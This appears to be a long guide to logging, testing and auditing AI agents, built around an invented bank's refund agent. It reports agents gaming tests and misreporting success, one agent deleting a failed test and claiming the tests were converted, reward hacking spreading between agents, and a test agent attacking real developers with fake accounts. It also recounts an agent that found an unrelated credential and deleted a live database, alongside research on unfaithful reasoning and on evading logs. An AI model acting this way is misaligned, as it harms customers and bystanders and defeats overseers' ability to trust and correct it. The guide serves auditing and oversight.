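Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, record the requested action separately from the one that ran, because software may block or change a request. The log should also include failed attempts. Suppose an agent requests a £230 refund, the checking program holds the request, and the agent cuts the amount to £180 a minute later. Without the first request in the log, the £180 refund would look routine. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, add that the log should capture the agent's goals, permissions and settings when the agent starts work.

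A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rules that software can test. For example, if a bank doesn't record when a clerk approved a £450 refund, nobody can tell whether she approved it before or after the money left.

The approval also has to name the exact action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve each outside email with an attachment. The agent's chat window logs a confirmation for one email, but the separate server that issues approvals has no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the firm's claim to have followed its policy fails. At the bank, a separate approval service could record the clerk, the card and the amount, so that her approval of £450 could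 not cover a refund of £540.

### The record of a £180 refund

In this invented case, a furniture shop has charged a customer £180 twice. The log has a separate entry for each event, and the case number brings them together:

| Part | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Dispute 48213, refund requested at 10:14:07 on 12 November 2026 |
| Version | Dispute agent 3.2, prompt 14, rules 22, and the supplier's exact model version |
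| Authority | A ten-minute token for this dispute, under scope version 5, which the head of card disputes approved |
| Instructions and inputs | The full prompt, the customer's message and her photograph of the receipt |
| Tool calls and results | The card search found two £180 payments to the shop on 9 November, four minutes apart, and the refund search found nothing |
| Request | Refund £180 to the same card because the shop charged twice |
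| Rule checks | All passed: her payment, not yet refunded, with a matching second payment; £180 of the £200 dispute limit, £180 of her £400 limit for 90 days, and £2,120 of the £20,000 daily limit |
| Escalation check | Estimated chance of error 0.9 per cent, threshold 2.8 per cent, no staff-service marker |
| Approvals and overrides | The rules required no approval, and nobody overrode the agent |
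| Who could stop it | The team leader on duty, by name, until the two-hour hold ended at 12:14:07 |
| Final effect | The payment system paid £180 at 12:14:09, with its own reference number |
| Agent's explanation | "The shop took the same payment twice", labelled as the agent's own statement |
| Protection | A fingerprint of each entry and of the one before it |

The record includes the figures behind each check because the bank may change its limits later. If the record showed only "passed", an auditor would have to work out what the limit was that morning and how much the agent had already paid.

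### How a hash chain exposes later changes

Someone could edit the log to hide a mistake. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function to compute a short fingerprint for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint.

In a simple example, each entry's fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous entry's fingerprint by 31, adding the refund amount, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

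| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 becomes £80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £64 | 31 × 0 + 64 = 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | £180 | 31 × 64 + 180 = 2,164 | 30 | 27 |
| 3 | £45 | 31 × 30 + 45 = 975 | 5 | 9 |

If a forger changes the £180 to £80, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 27 instead of the 30 in the log. The forger could replace the 30 with 27, but then entry 3 no longer matches. To fix that, he has to recalculate every later entry, which changes the last fingerprint from 5 to 9. An auditor who kept a copy of the 5 will notice the change.

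This toy function would miss a change from £180 to £83, because both leave the same remainder. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, so an accidental match is practically impossible.

The auditor's copy matters because a forger who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain. The newest entry is also exposed, since no later entry depends on it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited entries at ten places in a log of 10,000, the chain alone detected nine of the edits and missed the one to the final entry. It also detected none of the alternative histories they built. Their full system, which publishes a fingerprint of each batch of entries on a public blockchain, detected both kinds of tampering, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries.

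The invented bank probably doesn't need a blockchain. It could send the latest fingerprint to its outside auditor every hour, or write it to storage that nobody can overwrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that such storage is enough for internal audits. They see more use for a blockchain when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed whose records to trust.

### Why an unaltered record can still be false

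A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a programming agent. They made its software omit the model's reply from the record in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14, and the hash chain verified on all 28 false records.

Records can also have gaps without any tampering. SWE-agent, another programming agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the software rejected the reply without recording either the reply or the rejection. This problem or one other left tool calls out of the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. The records looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a second log outside the agent's software.

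Careful reading misses many altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and mixed them with the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the unaltered ones. One AI reader did somewhat better, flagging 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the unaltered ones. In a later test, software that compared each record with an outside log found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

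The invented bank already has a second log, because its payment system records every refund. Each day, the bank can check each log for refunds missing from the other. If the payment system shows 201 refunds by the agent and the agent's log shows 200, the agent's log is missing one. A refund that appears only in the agent's log may never have reached the customer. The bank can't use the payment system to confirm what the agent read. For that, it would need an independent copy of the messages to and from the model.

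A gap in the log does not prove that someone broke a rule. If a storage fault destroyed an hour of approval records, Zhao and colleagues would call the bank's compliance for that hour undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failing. The bank should not count the refunds from that hour as approved.

### Why a model's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but they generate this text just as they generate the action, and the text may leave out something that affected the result. An investigator who reads "two identical payments, so one is a mistake" before a refund request may be wrong to conclude that this is why the model requested the refund.

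Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint when it changes the answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, but the problem persists. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 15 models with downloadable weights, and all 15 were less likely to acknowledge a preference picked up from a tool's result than one from the user's message. The dispute agent gets much of its information through tools, so a misleading line in a shop's record might affect its decision without appearing in its reasoning.

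However, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked far better than monitoring only its actions and final answers. Earlier research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. The results also depend on the method. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), the measured mismatch between agents' stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold depending on how the researchers extracted the decision from the text.

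Experts disagree about whether to log an agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging it, along with plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it may contain private information, and suppliers may forbid customers to log it. A bank that can get the reasoning should probably keep it as a source of leads, but label it as the agent's own account. Without that label, readers may trust it too much. In Dai and colleagues' main test, AI readers overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words.

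A better way to find a cause is to change one thing and run the case again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this with a model that had misread a short piece of code. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the names had misled it. If the bank suspected that a line in a receipt had caused a refund, it could run the dispute 30 times with the line and 30 times without it. The bank would need the exact inputs, prompt and settings, and the supplier would have to keep the old model available.

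Reasons matter most when the law requires the firm to give them. A US lender that refuses credit must accurately tell the applicant the main reasons, as Guda and colleagues explain. If the lender copied those reasons from the model's reasoning, it could unknowingly give the applicant a false explanation.

### When several agents or companies hold the record

The dispute agent might ask a second agent to read a receipt. If the second agent reads £180 as £130, the dispute agent's log contains only the £130 it received. To find the source of the error, the bank needs the request, the image and the answer that passed between the agents. Guda and colleagues came to treat messages between agents, rather than individual model calls, as the main unit of audit evidence.

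Each handover should record which agent asked, what authority it passed on and the fingerprint of the entry that led to the request. An auditor can then follow the chain back from the receipt reader to the dispute agent and the customer's case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* makes whoever runs the system that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping these trails consistent. The DRCF warns that customers may struggle to tell which organisation to complain to when several agents are involved, so the bank should give its own customers a single contact.

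Actions are harder to reconstruct because suppliers hold part of the record. The software company may have the full prompts and the model provider a copy of each call, while the bank has only a record of the refund. The bank's contract should specify who writes each record, how quickly the bank can get it and how long the supplier keeps it. If a supplier deleted its logs after 30 days, the bank would be unable to explain a refund that a customer questioned in the third month.

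The model provider's copy can also serve as a check. In one set of Dai and colleagues' runs, the calls stored by the provider matched the outside log exactly. A bank could likewise compare its own log with the provider's, as long as the software company cannot edit both.

### How long to keep the records

The EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems is short by the standards of regulated work. Under the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a bank must keep enough supporting records to reconstruct the transactions it monitors, generally for five years after the customer relationship ends, though it does not have to keep them for more than ten years in total. US hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, must keep medical records for at least five years, and state law may require longer. If an agent's log records why a patient received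 a drug, the hospital would be wise to keep it as long as the rest of the patient's record.

UK data protection law, by contrast, requires firms to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary. Customers can ask a firm to erase their data, but the firm can refuse where another law requires it to keep the records. Deciding how much the agent's log needs to contain is harder. To reconstruct the £180 refund, the bank needs the two payments and the receipt, but not the customer's other payments that year, even if the search tool returned them. A narrower search would keep much of this unneeded data out of the log.

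Once the retention period ends, the money laundering rules generally require the bank to delete personal data it obtained to comply with them. Deleting an entry would break the hash chain, so the bank can store the contents encrypted, chain only their hashes, and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which the personal details become unreadable but the chain can still be verified and still shows what the system decided.

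This method has two weaknesses. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, one master key for each batch can recreate the keys to individual entries, so destroying only a customer's own key doesn't make the entries unreadable. They do not claim that their method satisfies data protection law everywhere. Short facts are also easy to guess from their fingerprints. Someone who knew that a fingerprint stood for a refund of up to £200 could try all 20,000 possible amounts in a moment. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to each fact before taking its fingerprint, then destroying that number along with the key. It also has to make sure that no readable copy remains with its suppliers or in backups.

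## Testing and auditing the agent

An audit trail exists only once the agent is at work, so before launch the hypothetical bank has to prepare its own test cases and see how the agent handles them.

### Choosing the test cases

For the dispute agent, a test set might have five groups:

| Group | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disputes | A shop charged £64 twice | The agent refunds £64 once, to the right card |
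| Cases for a person | A £64 dispute from a customer with the staff-service marker | No money moves, and the case reaches a suitable clerk with its evidence |
| Requests outside scope | A customer asks for an overdraft while she waits | The agent arranges nothing and passes the request on |
| Faults in other systems | The ledger stops responding after the agent requests a refund | The agent marks the case as unfinished and doesn't request a second refund |
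| Misleading documents | A receipt contains text meant to steer the agent | The agent treats the text as evidence and stays within scope |

The bank can draw ordinary disputes at random from past cases, but it has to deliberately add cases from the other groups. If 1 per cent of customers have the staff-service marker, a random sample of 500 disputes will include only about five from those customers.

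Past disputes also need preparation before the agent is tested on them, because the ledger already shows what the clerk decided. The bank should restore its test ledger to how it looked on the day the customer complained. Coding agents have exploited a similar flaw in SWE-bench Verified, a popular bug-fixing test. According to NIST, some searched a project's history and found information about its later state.

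The tests should also count the requests that the checking program holds or refuses, because the count shows how much the bank depends on that program.

An agent may handle the same case differently each time. If it wrongly pays a marked customer's claim once in 20 attempts, a single run will miss the fault 95 per cent of the time. The bank would need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Since the bank would learn little about other cases from those runs, it might run most cases five times and use 59 runs only for cases where one mistake would do serious harm.

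### Why an agent can pass without doing the work

Agents sometimes reach the required result by a route the task didn't allow, which researchers call cheating or reward hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules as cheating. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it some of the time. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong in less than half of cases.

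If the bank scored its agent on how many disputes it closed within a day, the agent could improve its score by marking disputes as withdrawn when customers were slow to reply. The bank should therefore score each test from the ledger and the case record, and check every action against the scope. The agent's own summary is poor evidence. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the tests were converted.

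People and AI judges can both miss cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by building shortcuts into its tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. The bank could add a button to its test system that closes a dispute without a decision, and have software log every use. This would detect only the shortcuts the bank had thought of, so somebody would still need to read a sample of complete runs.

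Tests of one agent can also miss faults that appear when several work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. If copies of the dispute agent can read each other's case notes, the bank should test them together and remove examples of cheating from the notes, because rejecting the cheats may not be enough.

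### Choosing a model with Gray Swan's results

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of AI models. It includes a cheating test that scores each of 20 models on its average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was still using.

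The table combines figures from Gray Swan and Faisal:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
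| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A bank would need a very good reason to let a model make payments if it cheated in half of these runs. Small differences between models' cheating rates matter much less. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its exact rank is uncertain.

Scores vary by model version as well as by developer. Scores for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so a bank that chose Google for its best score but ran an older, cheaper model could get an agent that performs very differently. The ranking also depends on the risk being tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, a constant risk for an agent that reads strangers' receipts.

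The bank can't use these rates to forecast its own breaches (0.8 per cent of 10,000 disputes would be 80 a month), because Gray Swan didn't test card disputes and the bank's controls would block some of the shortcuts. The results are more useful for drawing up a shortlist, which the bank then tests on its own cases. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. It also sells private tests to developers, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks.

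The wording of the task can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that a chess game would measure its own ability, and Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five attempts. With only five attempts, the true rate under the second wording could be as high as 45 per cent, but the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank should therefore test the agent with the exact prompt it will use at launch.

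### Keeping the tests contained

A test can cause harm if the agent can reach the outside world. In July 2026 AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents took unapproved action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

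The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to its tests. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

The invented bank's tests would be far less dangerous, but an agent connected to the live payment system could still pay real money to a made-up customer's card number. The bank should use a copy of its systems with no route to real payments or customers' email, limit the length of each run, and have someone on hand who can stop it. An engineer should also try to reach the live systems from inside the copy to confirm that it is isolated. Anthropic has had four other incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration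 mistake had connected it to the open internet.

If the agent breaks its limits in a test, the bank shouldn't excuse it just because the agent wrote that the customer was fictional. AISI's researchers replayed the July challenge and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without a valid basis, that its targets were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to still treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault.

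### Who examines the agent

Banks usually spread this work across three groups of their own staff, and outsiders add a further check:

| Who | What they do for the dispute agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operating team | Runs the tests, reads samples each week and fixes faults | It wants the agent to succeed |
| Risk function | Challenges the scope, risk tier and test plan, and repeats some tests | It may depend on the operating team's data |
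| Internal audit | Examines the work of both groups and reports to the board's audit committee | It still belongs to the bank and may lack AI specialists |
| Outsiders, such as certifiers and regulators | Examine the bank against a standard or the law | They visit briefly and may see only what the bank shows them |

Auditors rely on evidence the operating team collects, but the team's own checks aren't an audit, because the team runs the agent. If the risk function only reruns the team's 500 test cases, it will probably get the same result and miss the same problems. It should also write some of its own cases, preferably with help from a clerk who has dealt with awkward customers.

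Internal audit can also question rules that everyone else takes for granted. For example, it found that Guda and colleagues' agents were still applying an old identity-check policy.

### What a certificate covers

Suppliers often offer a certificate as proof that an agent is safe. Its value depends on what the auditor examined:

| What the auditor examined | Example | What a good result shows | What it doesn't show |
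|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The firm has policies, responsibilities and a process for finding and correcting AI problems | Whether a particular agent behaves well |
| Controls | SOC 2 Type 2 report | The controls the firm described worked over a period of months | Whether those controls are enough for this agent |
| Behaviour, usually with some controls | AIUC-1 certificate | The agent met the standard's requirements in the tests | How it behaves with another model, prompt or set of tools |

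ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The organisation decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so the bank should check that it covers the team that builds its agent.

SOC 2 is an American framework for accountants' reports on a firm's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over time. The dispute agent's credential had a fault that allowed it to close accounts, and even a clean Type 2 report could miss it. If the stated control was that a manager approves every credential, and a manager approved this one, the control would pass the test despite the fault.

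AIUC-1 is a newer standard written for agents. It covers security, safety, reliability and accountability, and combines a review of controls with technical tests that certificate holders must repeat at least every three months. The company behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for agents. That gives it a reason to care about failures, but it also benefits when more firms qualify.

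A supplier could hold all three certificates and still sell the bank an agent that pays false parcel claims, if nobody has tested the agent with the bank's scope, prompt and tools. The certificates can save the bank some work in checking the supplier's security and management, leaving it more time to run its own tests.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose internal audit picks 300 of the month's 10,000 disputes at random and finds no action outside the agent's scope. If the agent had gone outside its scope in 1 per cent of all disputes, a sample with no breaches would occur only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent, which could still mean up to 100 breaches a month at this bank.

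A quick way to get this upper bound is to divide three by the number of clean cases. The last column assumes that an auditor checks each case in six minutes:

| Clean random cases | 95% upper bound on the breach rate | Possible breaches a month | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 300 | 10 hours |
| 300 | About 1% | 100 | 30 hours |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | 30 | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 10 | 300 hours |

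Lowering the upper bound on the breach rate tenfold takes ten times as much work. If the auditor finds one breach in 300 cases, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent, or 160 breaches a month.

The calculation is valid only if every dispute has the same chance of being selected. If the operating team picks the 300, or leaves out cases with missing files, the result could be far too favourable. The bank can spread the checks out, for example over six weeks at 50 cases a week, as long as the agent doesn't change in that time.

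### Looking for rare, severe breaches

Random samples often miss rare events. Suppose the agent wrongly closes one customer's account in a month of 10,000 disputes. A random sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including that case, and a sample of 3,000 has a 30 per cent chance. The auditor would have to read 9,500 cases for a 95 per cent chance of including it.

She can find it much faster by searching the account system for every closure made with the agent's credential. Other targeted searches could cover:

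- refunds to customers with the staff-service marker
- claims for just under £200
- smaller refunds that followed a request the checking program had refused
- cases open when the ledger failed

The bank needs random samples to estimate how common breaches are, and targeted samples to find the breaches it must not miss. A targeted sample can't provide an overall breach rate. If five of 100 suspicious cases are breaches, it doesn't follow that 5% of all the month's cases are.

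Targeted searches can also miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in that set. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

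If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including any of them. The wide search was clearly better, but rediscovering four known incidents is only a modest test of it, because a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Before trusting a search like this, the invented bank could plant a few dozen made-up breaches in a copy of its logs and count how many the search found.

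### Building an assurance case and attacking it

The bank now has test results, certificates, samples and searches, and needs to show how they support a decision to launch. It can do this with an assurance case, which sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence behind the argument. Engineers have long used safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, for railways and nuclear plants.

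Suppose the bank's main claim is that the agent will pay out no more than £20,000 a day and will act outside its scope in fewer than 1 per cent of disputes. Three smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay out more than £20,000 a day | Every refund must pass the checking program, and the payment system rejects any that doesn't | Every attempt to exceed the cap in the test copy failed |
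| The agent acts outside its scope in fewer than 1% of disputes | A random sample represents the agent's work | 300 trial disputes contained no breach |
| The bank will notice if either of these stops being true | Staff compare the logs daily, check samples weekly and can pause the agent | Records of the checks, and a drill in which staff stopped all payments within two minutes |

The claim about scope is the weakest. Three hundred clean cases barely support a breach rate below 1 per cent, and only if the reviewers would have recognised every breach. If they catch 80 per cent of breaches, the upper bound rises to 1.25 per cent, or 125 disputes a month. If they catch half, it rises to 2 per cent, and the bank would need 600 clean cases to support its claim.

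The trial disputes also date from before launch, when fraudsters hadn't yet learned how the agent responds, so the sample may not represent the disputes it will face in its third month. More trial cases wouldn't solve this. The bank could limit its claim to double charges, where it can check the agent's reason against its own ledger, and hold back missing-parcel claims until it has samples from live work. It could also commit to pausing the agent if the weekly checks find more than a set number of breaches.

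Someone outside the project should make these attacks, because the people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work on the safety case. A case for the dispute agent should therefore list the objections the bank couldn't answer, and the risk committee should read them before approving the launch.

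### When a change calls for a new audit

An audit result applies to the version the auditor examined. Suppose the software company replaces the model halfway through the month and the 300 sampled disputes divide evenly between the two versions. Each version has only 150 error-free cases, which gives an upper bound of about 2 per cent on its error rate. The auditor can't combine the two halves unless she has good reason to think both versions behave alike.

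The work to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What the bank repeats |
|---|---|
| Model | The full test set, the trial that sets the escalation thresholds, and the random sample after launch |
| Prompt | The full test set, with extra cases on whatever the new wording concerns |
| Tool or permission | The comparison of the credential with the scope, the choice of risk tier, tests of the new action, and old cases with the new tool available |
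| Limit or rule in the checking program | Tests just below, at and just above the limit, and a comparison of the program with the approved policy |

Old test cases matter when the agent gains a tool because it may use the tool where nobody expected it to. If the bank added a way to email shops for proof of delivery, the agent might also start emailing them about double charges, needlessly revealing customers' details.

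Repeating everything after each small edit would take a lot of work, and staff might avoid making useful changes. Automation can make the test set easy to run, so the bank can save its auditors' time for changes to the model, the scope or what the agent can do. The bank can also give a new version 5 per cent of disputes at first, while the old version handles the rest. If that share is 500 cases a month, the bank would have 300 to check after about 18 days.

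None of this works if the bank doesn't know about the change. Its contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, and the bank can use the version record in the log to check whether it did. The bank also needs a new audit before it renews the agent's six-month approval, even if no software has changed.

### Independence, access and competence

The bank's audit can examine only a limited part of the model's internal workings, so it also relies on what the model's developer does. In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) details this and the other voluntary deadlines. By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical controls.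 The companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits of a developer's safety and security practices across the whole organisation. The audits would offer several levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a brief review from a deep and continuing one. The paper calls for independent, expert auditors with deep, secure and timely access to information.

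The American commitment is only a start toward independent auditing. Each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* examines the risks of this "auditee pays" arrangement and possible alternatives. An audit can still be useful when the company being audited pays for it. British banks pay their financial auditors, but those auditors answer to a regulator, the law restricts what else they can sell to the bank, and the bank has to put the work out to tender at least every ten years. Similar protections would make the AI commitment much stronger.

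None of the five deadlines covers what the auditor may see. An auditor who gets only policies and finished reports could confirm that a safety team exists, but would have little chance of discovering a model's unreported misconduct. To find that, she would need internal test results, incident records and the chance to run her own tests.

The deadlines don't set a standard of competence either. An accountancy firm can check whether a committee met, but detecting cheating is specialist work. AISI had to revise its automated monitor several times and still reviews transcripts by hand.

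The order of the dates is also a problem, because an audit needs criteria and the companies' minimum standards are due a month after they hire their auditors. An auditor who helped write those standards would be checking her own work. The auditors also have no set date to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

A bank that buys from one of these companies should therefore ask who the auditor was, which model versions she tested, what she could see, what she found and what the company has fixed. If the company refuses to share even a summary, the bank should give the audit little weight.

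The bank should apply the same tests to its own auditors. The audit committee, rather than the head of card disputes, should choose the auditors and agree their fee. The auditors need direct access to the logs and a test copy of the agent, so that they don't depend on files the operating team has selected. The audit team should include someone who knows how to test AI agents and someone who has settled card disputes, because either could miss faults the other would recognise.

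## Responding when an agent acts outside its scope

Sometimes a customer finds a breach before any auditor does. The invented bank's dispute agent still has a credential that lets it close accounts. Suppose that at 9:40 on a Monday it tries to mark a dispute as closed but sends the customer's account number by mistake, which closes her account. Her rent payment fails on Wednesday, and she phones the bank at 12:40 that day, 51 hours after the closure.

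### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

The team leader should pause the agent as soon as she suspects it closed the account. An unnecessary hour-long pause delays about 25 refunds, which is far less harmful than closing another account. Her stop control makes the checking program refuse all refunds, but it doesn't block the tool that closed the account, because that tool connects directly to the account system. The bank also has to revoke the agent's credential in that system, then confirm the revocation worked by trying to close a dummy account with the same credential.

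Staff should disable the agent without deleting it. An engineer who removes the agent's login as a precaution may also erase the list of its permissions, which is the best evidence of the fault. Before anyone repairs anything, the bank copies the logs, the prompt, the model version and the login's permissions as they stood on Monday. It also asks the software company and the model provider to pause any routine deletion of their records.

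Next, the bank limits the harm. It searches the account system for every closure under the agent's credential and finds two more that month. All three customers may have wages on the way to a closed account, so the bank holds incoming payments for them and offers emergency cash. It also needs people to do the agent's work. The agent normally settles about 200 disputes a day, which would take clerks 50 hours at 15 minutes each.

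### Whom to tell, and by when

The bank should tell the three customers at once what happened and what it is doing about it. Reporting to the authorities depends on the law, and the deadlines are short. The table compares UK data protection law (the UK GDPR) with the rule on computer-security incidents that American federal banking regulators share:

| | UK GDPR | US rule for banks |
|---|---|---|
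| What the bank reports | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | A computer-security incident that has materially disrupted the bank's business, or is reasonably likely to |
| Who receives the report | The data protection regulator, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | The bank's main federal regulator |
| When the clock starts | When the bank becomes aware of the breach | When the bank determines that such an incident has occurred |
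| Deadline | 72 hours for the regulator; "without undue delay" for the people affected | 36 hours |
| What a supplier must do | Tell the bank without undue delay | Tell the bank as soon as possible if services fail, or are likely to fail, for four hours or more |

Under the UK GDPR, a personal data breach includes accidental loss or alteration of data as well as theft, so a mistaken closure may count. If staff confirm the cause at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, the bank has until 3 p.m. on Saturday to report it, because the 72-hour limit includes weekends. It can report in stages while it is still investigating. Closing three accounts would probably not trigger the American rule, but closing 40,000 might. The FCA separately requires firms to notify it immediately of some serious matters, such as a failure that could stop a firm serving its customers properly and cause them serious harm.

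A wrong £90 refund may not trigger any of these duties, but the bank still needs an internal rule for such cases. Otherwise, its staff will decide each time whether a breach is worth reporting.

### Reversing the damage and restarting

To reverse the closures, the bank reopens the accounts, refunds any fees and corrects any missed payments on the customers' credit records. Staff check what has happened since Monday before they repeat a failed payment, because the first customer may have paid her rent from another account. If her landlord has let the flat to someone else, the bank can't reverse that and can only compensate her.

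The investigation then has to explain why the agent tried to close an account and why the account system let it. The agent sent the wrong number. That could happen again with any model, so the bank has to fix the credential and the tool's direct connection to the account system.

To test the repair, the bank should attempt the closure directly and confirm that the system blocks it. A trial period with no closures wouldn't show that the repair worked, because at a rate of three closures in 10,000 disputes, the next 500 disputes would pass without one about 86 per cent of the time even if nobody had fixed anything. Someone from the risk function should approve the restart together with the agent's owner, since the owner has a backlog growing by 200 disputes a day.

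### PocketOS and the deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, gives the customer's account of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's database.

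The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a credential that would allow the deletion, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the volume that held the live database, which took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the credential to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. Crane argues that Railway, the host, offered no way to restrict a credential by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower credentials existed, although the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may have a point. A credential limited to one project would have reduced the damage the agent could do. But if PocketOS needed that credential to manage the live site's addresses,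 the agent might still have been able to delete that project's storage. To prevent that, Railway would have had to limit the credential by operation, as Crane wanted.

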